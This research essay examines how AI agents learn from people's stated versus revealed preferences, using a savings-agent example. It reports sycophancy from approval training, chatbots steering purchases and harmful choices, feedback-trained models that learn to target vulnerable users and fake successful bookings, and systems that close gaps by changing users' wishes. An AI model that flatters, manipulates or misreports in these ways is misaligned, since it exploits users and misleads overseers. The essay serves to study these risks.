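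The program can't determine from these comparisons how much of the 2.5 comes from help and how much from flattery. A chatbot that always gave the answer with the higher score would flatter every time, although 38 per cent of the raters preferred honesty. Training can thus turn a modest bias in the ratings into consistent behaviour. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same bonus.

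In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

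Approval can also favour answers that take over a person's decisions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of conversations with AI, which found that users can give higher ratings to "disempowering" exchanges. In one example, a chatbot writes someone's sensitive personal message word for word. A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who can't find the words for a condolence letter may be glad of the help for years. But the rating would be the same if they later wished they had written the letter themselves.

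Cheng and colleagues studied how often people treat a chatbot as an oracle, asking it to make a judgement or decision on a personal question. Asking "Should I quit my job?" counts, but asking for ways to think about the decision does not. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages, and received a report on how they had used AI. They had underestimated how often they used it as an oracle, and after seeing the report, many were surprised and unhappy and said they meant to do it less.

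These people judged their own behaviour with an accurate record in front of them, so their judgments are closer to endorsed preferences than clicks or answers from memory are. But some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since a report that counts "oracle" requests implies that there is something wrong with making them. Many of those who resolved to cut down will presumably fail, as people do with resolutions to exercise.

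Sycophancy may encourage this kind of reliance. Cheng and colleagues analysed another study, in which 1,015 people talked to chatbots over a longer period, and found that those with sycophantic or biased chatbots made more oracle requests. If the flattery caused this, a company that trains on approval could increase demand for answers that win approval.

Using an AI can also change the preference that its developer is trying to learn. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Overall, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a person rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. It rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to personal conversations and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those who could talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal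 topics. The change apparently depended on what people talked about, not only on talking to an AI every day.

Someone whose preference has shifted in this way may both say they want to confide in an AI and choose to do so, which leaves no gap to detect. To detect the change, an assistant would need a record of what the person said a month earlier, and even that wouldn't show whether they had learned something about themselves or slipped into a habit.

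How people judge advice can also differ from which adviser they choose next. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from three AI advisers. One recommended a decision that fitted their values, and another gave reasons that fitted them. When participants later chose advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards those whose recommended decisions fitted their values. They could also decline help at that stage, which may have affected the comparison. But a developer who looked only at how participants judged the advice could have been wrong about which adviser they would want to use.

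### What each experiment counted as success

| Experiment | What it compared | How it judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Past choices and written instructions | Later choices | Choices slightly better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Past decisions, with and without conversation | Later decisions | Conversation added nothing detectable |
| Chen and colleagues | People's forecasts and recommenders | Later ratings | Forecasts better |
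| Milli and colleagues | Tweets ranked by engagement and recent tweets | What people said they wanted to see | Engagement slightly better overall, worse for politics |
| Popowski and colleagues | Feeds from an interview and from a first description | Which feed people said they preferred | Interview better |

Systems tended to do well when researchers judged them by the same kind of evidence they had learned from, whether that was people's choices or their words. This is partly because people repeat their errors. If present bias led the man to open gossip yesterday, it will probably do so tomorrow, and an agent that learned from his clicks will score well by predicting it. If he exaggerates his interest in the courts when he writes to the app, he will probably exaggerate it again in a survey, and an agent that learned from his words will score well by predicting his answer.

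The experiments agree more on how to ask than on whether the answers help. Questions about a particular film or city brought out things that more general information about a person's taste had missed. Cruz and colleagues found that words add something even when a system already knows a person's choices, as did Chen and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of it. The value of words probably depends a good deal on why people say them, since the players in Zhang and colleagues' game could profit from a false promise, while a MovieLens member had nothing to gain from a false forecast.

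None of these experiments tested whether learning from choices or from words gives people more of what they would endorse. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people a news app that learns from their clicks or one that learns from their requests. After a month, they could show each person what both versions would have picked, unlabeled, and ask them to pay a small amount to keep the one they preferred. Some people might pay only to feel serious, so the researchers would also have to check what people read and whether they were glad they had read it. This experiment would still miss people's wishes about what others use, like those of the students who would have paid to remove TikTok from the whole campus.

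## The argument for an explicit model, and the rival proposals

Designers can't wait for the results of such an experiment, because an AI agent that shops for someone has to respond each time that person's words and choices conflict. Suppose a woman has $500 left each month after rent and bills, and asks her agent to help her save $400 towards a deposit on a flat. During the month she also asks it to buy a jacket for $120, headphones for $90, concert tickets for $110 and a birthday present for $60. That leaves her with $120, and the next month goes the same way. Most of her requests come after ten at night.

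Her requests to buy things are instructions as well as choices, so even an agent that only wants to do as she says must decide which instruction to follow. With a gap model, it could record possible reasons for the conflict and take them into account. No single author seems to have made the full case for giving AI systems such a model, but one can assemble it from the work of several:

1. People's words and choices often differ, and in partly predictable ways.
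2. A system that ignores this treats either the words or the choices as the whole truth.
3. A system can estimate the causes of the gap well enough to help.
4. People can inspect and correct an explicit model, but not an implicit one.
5. A system can use the model in ways that the people it works for accept.

Even if all of this is true, the model might not be worth having if it led to manipulation or a loss of privacy.

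### Whether a system can ignore the gap

The research on health behaviour and hypothetical payments is good evidence that gaps are common. But some apparent gaps come from the way researchers ask, and others are changes of mind. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, cite a study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured preferences, as can happen with ratings of AI responses.

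These cases are a reason to include "no real gap" among the model's explanations, but the gap still isn't safe to ignore, because the woman has missed her target by $280 two months in a row, both times in the same direction.

A system without a gap model can still use both people's words and their choices, so the claim that it must treat one record as the whole truth is too strong. The language models in Ellis and Huang's experiment were already weighing people's past choices against their instructions, but nobody had told the users how. A capable model might even draw sensible conclusions from the woman's late-night shopping. The argument should therefore start from the weaker premise that a system without a gap model combines words and choices in proportions its user didn't choose and can't see. This premise is enough, but it makes the argument depend more on the value of being able to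 inspect the gap model.

### How good the estimate has to be

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why a system will have trouble learning people's errors. Designers could give it a list of known biases, but any bias missing from the list would distort its estimate of what the person wants. Or the system could learn the biases and the preferences together, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. If so, the woman may buy the first decent jacket she sees because comparing twenty isn't worth an evening, but she won't keep buying whatever she likes least. The assumption is less useful for deciding whether her late-night purchases are lapses or treats.

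Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, are more pessimistic. They set aside "deep preferences", those that would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments, as the hardest to elicit. These are close to what the woman would endorse. They think that where deep preferences differ from what a user says or does, developers should impose limits that don't depend on learning from that user. For the woman, this might mean a standard monthly spending cap, which would also restrict someone who had just moved house and needed a bed.

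Yet Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe how attitude to risk is surprisingly easy to measure. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Their reports of smoking and traffic offences also helped predict it, and these answers predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money. One underlying tendency accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between people, so context still mattered a lot. Asking how often someone regrets a purchase might work similarly, though people may find regret more embarrassing to report than a taste for risk.

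How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on what the agent does with it. Suppose that preventing a purchase the woman would regret is worth 60 to her, and that refusing one she would be glad of costs her 100. If p is the probability that she would regret the headphones, refusing is better than buying them at once only if

60p > 100(1 − p)

so p must be above 62.5 per cent. Now suppose the agent waits until morning and checks that she still wants them. If waiting makes her drop half of the purchases she would regret, and costs her 10 when she would be glad of the purchase, it is worthwhile if

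30p > 10(1 − p)

so p need only be above 25 per cent. Refusing would be better than waiting only if p were above 75 per cent. An agent that is barely better than a coin toss at spotting regret could therefore justify a short delay but not a refusal. If it delayed everything, though, she would probably stop using it.

### What inspection adds

The program that learns from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers is usually a neural network, like the chatbot itself. Rodemann and colleagues point out that neither network is easy to interpret, and that any bias in the ratings becomes hard to separate from everything else the chatbot has learned. They would rather have developers write down the principles a system should follow, so that others can see them and object. An explicit gap model similarly lets others see an agent's beliefs about one person and object to them.

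Suppose the woman's agent has noted that she makes most of her requests after ten at night and is probably giving in to temptation when tired. She reads the note and corrects it in a few seconds, explaining that she works late shifts and has no other time to shop. If the agent had made the same guess without recording it, she would have noticed only that it kept asking her to wait, and she wouldn't have known what to correct.

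But a readable note is no use if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on it. The agent might accept her correction but still treat every late request as a lapse. Developers can test for this by changing only the note and checking whether the agent still delays her purchases.

Notes that people delete because they are true are harder to deal with. Suppose the woman buys clothes mainly to keep up with her colleagues but sincerely believes otherwise, as Robin Hanson's theory of hidden motives would predict. If she deletes a note saying so, the model becomes less accurate. The agent could instead record that she usually buys clothes within two days of an office party. She can check that against her receipts without admitting to any motive, and the agent can keep several explanations open. But her right to correct the model isn't worth much unless she can also make it less accurate.

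### Help that people would accept

People often want help to do better than they would alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that users may not want an AI to act as they do if they think it could do better, in which case the best policy might be "do as I say, not as I do". They also distinguish a proxy, which represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk its developer has set, or tightly limited, to get good results. By analogy, a proxy for the woman would shop as she does. But people who install a savings tool presumably expect it to be stricter than they are, since otherwise they wouldn't need it.

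The agent has to raise the subject carefully, because telling someone that she says one thing and does another sounds like an accusation of hypocrisy. *The function of hypocrisy norms* (2025) notes that people often condemn hypocrisy whether or not it does any harm. Hallsworth, in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, argues that constantly looking for contradictions distorts the problems people are trying to solve. The woman would soon switch off an agent that began each month by listing her broken resolutions, even if the agent's list were accurate.

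Hanson argued in 2026 that reforms based on the details of people's professed motives will typically fail when their real motives differ, unless the reforms also serve those hidden motives. Suppose the woman goes to concerts partly to keep her place in a group of friends. A plan that forbids concerts would get her the deposit sooner if she followed it, but she will probably abandon it and go back to saving $120 a month. If the plan allows the tickets and the birthday present but cuts out the jacket and headphones, she can save $330. That is less than she asked for, but she is more likely to keep it up.

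Hanson sees this pattern in medicine, schooling, politics and charity, but he doesn't measure it. He accepts that stated motives usually have some force, and he expects less trouble in areas where people are willing to admit their motives. A fairly easy test of his claim would be to compare how long people stick to savings plans with and without room for spending with friends.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a reason to think the agent could be wrong to stop taking the woman's stated goal seriously just because it has so little effect on her. In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, Critch (2024) considers companies that say nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without adequate regulation, and then build it anyway. If a company is open about this and uses its position to push for regulation, Critch calls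 its hypocrisy reformative, and thinks it can do more good than abstaining. If the company dismisses regulation as hopeless, its hypocrisy is erosive, because it weakens the norm the company professes. A company that calls for regulation in public and covertly undermines it is even worse.

Part of this reasoning doesn't apply to the woman. A company that abstains may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but her savings grow whenever she stops spending, whatever anyone else does. Critch's test is still useful in her case, because it checks whether someone acts in support of the standard they profess. If she has opened a separate savings account or asked the agent to be firmer with her, she is trying to live up to her goal, and the agent should help her even though she keeps falling short. Lowering the goal to match her spending would close the gap without helping her. If she has turned down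 every offer to make saving easier, she may only like saying she has the goal, though people who overestimate their self-control turn down such offers too.

Hanson's and Critch's advice is therefore easier to combine than it appears. The agent can keep the woman's stated goal as the aim and use what it suspects about her other motives to decide how to pursue it.

Some comments on Critch's post object to calling such behaviour hypocrisy. One points out that a person can argue for higher taxes without donating to the government, because she wants a rule for everyone. Another asks about people who compete in a rat race while calling for its abolition. This describes Ruth and Omar, who both work late but would rather go home. They say what they want everyone to do, but choose what is best for themselves while others keep working late, so a gap model that recorded them as weak-willed would be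 wrong.

### One purchase under five other rules

Suppose that at eleven one night the woman asks her agent to buy the $90 headphones. Without a gap model, the agent could follow one of several simpler rules:

| Rule | What the agent would probably do |
|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Buy them if the latest instruction counts, or refuse if the savings plan does |
| Follow choices | Buy them, and perhaps suggest a case to go with them |
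| Follow the norms of an assistant's role | Mention the effect on her savings and let her decide |
| Follow axioms of rational choice | Point out that her plan and her purchases conflict, without favouring either |
| Ask the user | Ask if she is sure, and hear that she is |

An agent that follows her latest instruction respects her authority over her own money, and she can easily predict what it will do. But her request for help with saving then has almost no effect, since every later request overrides it. If the agent gives priority to the savings plan instead, the plan may override too many of her later requests. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to overgeneralise from instructions, so an agent told to save money might also refuse to pay a dentist. They add that instructions work best when a user knows what she wants and how to say it.

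An agent that follows her choices, or "does as I do", doesn't rely on her memory or her wish to look sensible. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that past behaviour may also be the better guide to what a user would actually do. However, the agent may read too much into her record, for instance by assuming that she compared the headphones with everything else on sale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can represent someone's preferences in a narrow setting such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost, but they don't expect such scores to carry over to other settings. The agent may learn from the woman's purchases exactly which headphones she likes at $90 without learning whether she would rather have them or a flat. And if it learns to buy things before she asks, she will lose the few minutes in which she might have changed her mind.

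Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. A good general-purpose assistant would admit its uncertainty about what the user wants and help her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It would recognise that her values can take priority over an immediate request, leave her free to change those values, and respect other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this but describe it badly. Raters who compare two chatbot answers mostly judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, takes up Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism that current methods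 treat preferences about a model's behaviour as instances of people's values.

This is a good account of how an assistant should behave, but the assistant still needs to understand the gap. It can put the woman's values ahead of a passing request only if it can tell them apart, and the deposit may matter deeply to her or may be her mother's idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an assistant use structured models of human decision-making to estimate its user's goals, and they treat learning a user's preferences as separate from learning how to help. An assistant could therefore use a model of the gap to make the estimate, while following the norms of its role in deciding what to do with it.

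It is also unclear which role the woman's agent has. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that professional bodies set standards for lawyers, while personal assistants and their clients mostly settle the terms between themselves. The woman has asked her agent to act both as a financial adviser, who would probably question the headphones, and as a personal shopper, who would look for a discount.

Rodemann and colleagues propose following axioms because they think people are reasonably good at stating principles of rational choice but rather bad at acting on them. Their main example is transitivity. If someone prefers the jacket to the tickets and the tickets to the headphones, she should prefer the jacket to the headphones. Studies find that people who fully accept this principle often break it, especially when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues attribute these lapses to losing track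 of the options and think a machine shouldn't copy them. They recommend a procedure that infers what it can from a person's earlier answers and asks her only about the remaining pairs, so that her final ranking is always transitive.

The procedure can hide an inconsistency without resolving it. Suppose the woman would choose the jacket over the tickets, the tickets over the headphones, and the headphones over the jacket. If the agent asks about the first two pairs, it will infer that she prefers the jacket to the headphones and rank the jacket first. If it asks about the tickets and the headphones, then the headphones and the jacket, it will rank the tickets first. What she gets therefore depends on the order of the questions, and she never learns that her preferences form a loop.

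Her problem with saving may not involve a loop, since she could rank everything in the shop consistently and still spend too much. Her conflict would at least violate an axiom against reversing plans just because the moment has come, but she could satisfy that axiom either by saving or by giving up on the flat. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, expected utility theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. An agent that follows only axioms can therefore tell her that something has to change, but not whether it should be her spending or her plan.

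Rodemann and colleagues support their case with an experiment comparing two ways of choosing each next word from the same small language model, GPT2-XL. The first method's text scored higher for resemblance to human writing (87 to 83), while the second's scored higher on a fixed standard that rewards coherence and variety (90 to 82). Human judges found the second method's text more coherent 66 per cent of the time, so imitating what people write is not always the best way to give them what they like to read. But the evidence that the fixed standard was better came from the judges' preferences, which is an odd basis for trusting standards over observed preferences. It is also much easier to agree on a standard for good prose than on one for how a woman should spend $90.

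The remaining option is to ask her. This leaves her in charge and needs no theory of her mind, but her answer depends on when the agent asks. She wants the headphones at eleven at night and the deposit on Sunday afternoon. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining observation with questions afterwards, such as how satisfied a user was with a trade. That would catch purchases she regrets individually. But she may be happy with the jacket, the headphones and the concert, and unhappy only that they came to $320. The agent should then show her the total and ask about the whole month.

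The agent could also ask her on Sunday what to do the next time she wants something late at night. If she chooses a delay until morning, the agent has a clear instruction about how to handle her other instructions. This seems the best of the rival policies for her, and it may be all she needs. But an agent that asks about everything will end up with few answers, as MovieLens did. To ask only the useful questions, it needs some idea of when and why her answers change. If it keeps that idea in a form she can read, it already has a small gap model.

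### What people will pay for

Companies may build AI systems around the policy that sells, even if another would be better for users. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made a similar prediction in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a long-running forum thread. He expected that if developers solve the main technical and coordination problems, AI systems will serve people's "primarily selfish individual revealed preferences", meaning the preferences that show in how people spend their income, whatever they consider morally correct. He argued that most people spend their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and that moral arguments seldom change what they buy. People might conclude after long reflection that eating meat is wrong, he wrote, but they face little pressure to reflect.

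Michael St. Jules replied in Barnett's thread that this overstates the difference between what people buy and what they endorse. Most people probably think that eating meat is fine, so their shopping doesn't conflict with their actual values, even if it conflicts with values they might reach later. He also pointed out that people influence companies through boycotts, laws and political pressure as well as through purchases. A forecast based only on household spending would have missed the promises many companies made after campaigns to use only cage-free eggs, because few shoppers were buying such eggs.

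Barnett's forecast is still plausible for everyday products. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI developers with public-spirited missions face market incentives, because they need to raise capital. But people also buy ways to restrain themselves. The woman might choose her agent on a Sunday afternoon, when she is thinking about the flat, and pay extra for one that makes her wait until morning. A market that responded to this purchase would serve her professed ideal.

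Much then depends on how the company makes its money. Suppose it takes a 5 per cent commission on everything the agent buys for her. It earns $19 a month while she spends $380, but would earn only $5 if she saved $400 and spent the remaining $100, so each month that the agent helps her save costs the company $14. With a flat subscription, it would lose nothing when she saved, and might keep her as a customer for longer. But a subscription doesn't guarantee that the agent will help. The health clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied also charged a flat fee, and collected it for months from members who had stopped coming.

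## What could go wrong if an AI holds such a model, and what limits are proposed

A company that earns a commission on the woman's purchases could profit from the same notes that would help her save. If her agent has recorded that she regrets many of the things she buys after ten at night, it could hold her late requests until morning, or it could suggest products late at night, when she is more likely to buy. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she would buy the $90 headphones on Sunday afternoon and a 40 per cent chance at eleven at night. With a 5 per cent commission, the suggestion is worth an average of 45 cents to the company in the afternoon and $1.80 at night. The agent can quadruple the company's expected income by waiting until she is tired, without telling her anything false.

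*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion offers reasons the person can examine. By this definition, an accurate description of the headphones can be part of a manipulation if the agent sends it at eleven because she won't be thinking about her deposit then.

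### How much it helps to know the person

Chatbots can steer people without such a model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". Readers chose a sponsored book 22 per cent of the time when the search engine ranked those books near the top, and 61 per cent of the time when the chatbot had instructions to talk them into one. Only 22 per cent of the chatbot group noticed any bias.

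The readers could then swap their book for $1. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most who kept them didn't change their minds when they learned what the chatbot had been doing. A preference that a seller has just created can therefore pass a standard test of revealed preference. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were presumably no worse than the others. This means the study measured how well the chatbot could steer readers' choices, not whether the steering harmed them.

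Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied harmful choices in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, though only in hypothetical situations. Their 233 participants discussed problems with an AI agent. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the agent had a hidden aim and in 12.8 per cent when it was neutral. The rate was similar (41.5 per cent) when the agent with a hidden aim was also given established psychological tactics.

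It is less clear how much personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. Giving the model information about the person, such as their existing opinion and sometimes their age and party, moved opinions by a further 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

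Smaller studies of personalised persuasion have had mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Francesco Salvi and three co-authors in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes the persuader as well as the information. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals that used the wrong personal details did worse than both. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues gave a manipulative assistant its users' personality scores and found no significant benefit. The estimated effect ranged from −19 to +20 points across four situations, so 120 participants were probably too few to show whether the scores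 helped the assistant.

Age, party and personality reveal little about when someone's resolve fails. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested information about a person's state at that moment, which is closer to what a gap model would contain. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of those conversations and in 26 per cent of the others.

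However, the chatbot that received the readings was also told to work out the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. These instructions may have made it more assertive regardless of the readings. Giving the chatbot somebody else's readings with the same instructions could test this.

None of these experiments gave a chatbot a record of when a person acts against their own aims. Such a record seems more useful to a manipulator than a list of demographic facts, but nobody has measured how much more. The book experiment suggests that sellers can already influence buyers considerably without one.

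### Models that learn whom to mislead

A company can also train a manipulative system unintentionally. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and some gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

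These users were also language models, and the researchers had given the susceptible ones traits such as gullibility. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would do so with real people. Still, it weakens the case for forbidding gap models. If training rewards a model for using people's weak points, the model could still learn them under a ban on keeping notes about them, and there would be no notes to inspect.

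Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a setting where the chatbot booked travel, it stopped pretending that failed bookings had gone through and began a different deception, putting people off their trips with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

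### Labels, warnings and rules

Labelling, the usual limit on advertising, had little effect in the book experiment. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers in advance and marked the sponsored books, 55 per cent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning.

Software that looks for manipulative language may not show how much people are influenced. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) applied several existing detectors to 1,035 conversations between people and chatbots, and most of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. Akbulut and colleagues found that, in conversations about public policy, a model told to use manipulative tactics used them in 30 per cent of its replies and a model given only a covert goal used them in 9 per cent, yet the two were about equally persuasive. A detector that checks wording would also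 miss a problem with timing, such as a polite, accurate message about headphones that arrives at eleven at night.

In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a second AI that watched the conversation and privately warned the user did better, cutting the manipulative assistant's success rate from 65 to 30 per cent. But it also lowered the rate of good decisions with honest assistants by 8.6 points, because it sometimes mistook ordinary advice for manipulation. Such a monitor would need much the same record of the woman's habits as the agent has in order to notice that offers keep arriving when she is tired, and that second copy would also need protection.

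The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Buying one pair of headphones probably doesn't meet that standard. The Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates, so repeated purchases that keep her from saving a deposit might meet it, but a regulator would have to show that the agent was responsible and not just her taste for headphones. Being tired also doesn't clearly fall under the vulnerabilities the Act lists, which are age, disability, and social or economic situation.

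The companies' own rules are broader. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. It also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their own interests, even if a business that uses Claude in its product instructs it to. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own.

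It is uncertain how well models follow such rules when a paying business wants something else. The book experiment used five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before the constitution. All five could sell sponsored books, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them, even when they were told to hide the sales effort.

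A more promising limit would restrict how the agent uses its notes. The company could promise that notes on the woman's temptations will only lead the agent to wait, ask or remind, and never to choose, time or word an offer. An auditor could test this by running the agent with and without the notes. If she buys more things she later regrets when the agent has the notes, the company is using them against her. But the auditor can't run this test without the logs and the agent's instructions, which the company holds.

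### Overruling people for their own good

An AI with no commercial motive can still do harm if it is too sure it knows what a person wants. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) raises a Kantian objection to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's preferences and help satisfy them. A patient might refuse a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. An AI designed to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into it. If she strongly objects to manipulation, it might instead coax her as one coaxes a child to take medicine.

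In both cases, the AI would value her agreement only because it leads to the treatment. For Wright, this treats her rational agency merely as a means, and an AI should instead respect her refusal first and help her with her fear second. The order matters if the help fails. If the patient has heard all about the anaesthetic and still refuses, Wright's AI stops, while an AI that values her agreement only for the treatment still has a reason to look for something that will work.

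This is a good objection to secret or forcible help, but it doesn't settle the shopper's case. The patient has made one decision, whereas the shopper asked her agent on Sunday to make her wait and tells it on Thursday night to go ahead. Respecting her will could mean following either instruction. A reasonable limit is for the agent to enforce only restrictions she has chosen, and to let her lift them, perhaps after an hour. This protects her authority, but she may save less because she can wait out the hour, and people who don't expect to be tempted won't choose any restriction.

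A diagnosis of temptation is also hard to disprove. If the woman complains about waiting, the agent can take her complaint as another sign that she is tempted. The agent should therefore decide in advance what evidence would count against the diagnosis. On the figures assumed earlier, a delay is worthwhile only if it leads her to drop more than one purchase in eight, so the agent should stop delaying her purchases if she still wants at least seven in eight the next morning. This test is imperfect, because she might confirm a purchase just to avoid admitting that the agent was right.

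### Notes that other people would like to read

Some of the personal agents that companies launched in 2026 can read a user's email and buy things through the user's accounts. Together, the emails and purchase records support conclusions that no single receipt would. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) includes profiles that language models wrote from a person's history to predict what would persuade that person. One describes somebody who values self-restraint, distrusts advice such as "be yourself" and worries about the harm people's impulses do to others.

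A note that the woman overspends to keep up with her colleagues would interest a shop, a lender or her employer. It could hurt her even if it were false, since she might never find out why the lender turned her down. An employer could use similar notes to learn which managers mainly want to protect their own posts. Criminals would find them useful too. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research in which language models profiled people from online data and wrote effective phishing emails.

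An agent's behavior can reveal what is in its notes, even if nobody steals them. A shop that sees her agent hold every order she makes after 10 p.m., then cancel some of them, can guess why and might offer discounts that expire at midnight. When an agent bargains with a shop's chatbot, each reply also reveals some information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) listed privacy norms for assistants' dealings with people and with each other among the questions that still needed research.

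Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, reliability or behaviour. This clearly covers modelling the gap between what someone says they want and what they choose. People have a right to see their data and correct mistakes, and companies must stop profiling them for direct marketing if they object. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

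These rights are harder to use against an inferred motive than against a wrong address, because the woman can prove where she lives but can't easily prove that she didn't buy a jacket out of envy. Explicit consent can also lift the restriction on automated decisions, and someone eager to try a new agent may agree to any terms.

Designers can reduce the privacy risk by keeping the notes on the user's own device, deleting them after a few weeks, and recording what the user does instead of why. But anyone who gets into the user's email and receipts can still work out the motives. The main argument for an explicit model is that the user can quickly read and correct it, but that also makes it just as easy for a thief to read.

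### Closing the gap by changing the person

If designers judge an agent by how small the gap is, it can succeed either by helping the woman to save or by getting her to give up on the flat, and the second may well be easier. The chatbot that put people off their trips did something similar, since a person who no longer wants to travel won't complain about a failed booking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences, so that it appears to be doing only what they want.

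Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose limits on how they may do so. In their model, the system's actions alter a person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

- It must not cause too much conflict between the person's urges, goals and deeper values.
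- The person must broadly endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
- It must not move their preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The first two conditions don't prevent an agent from talking the woman out of the flat. Her inner conflict would disappear whether she gave up the flat or the spending. And if she no longer wants the flat, she will probably look back and approve. Much therefore depends on the third condition, which Kanwal and Tran express as a budget for influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The system must satisfy

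Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is the total budget, and δ is supposed to limit how quickly the system changes her. Suppose we score how much she cares about the flat from 0 to 100, and compare two agents over four months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | – |
| Agent that changes her gradually | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 20 |
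| Agent that changes her at once | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 20 |

Both agents use 20 points of the budget. If δ is 7, the rule forbids the gradual change, which reaches a distance of 8, but permits the sudden one, which never exceeds 5. The second limit therefore restricts how far her preferences move, not how fast. To restrict the speed, designers would have to limit how much the distance changes from one month to the next.

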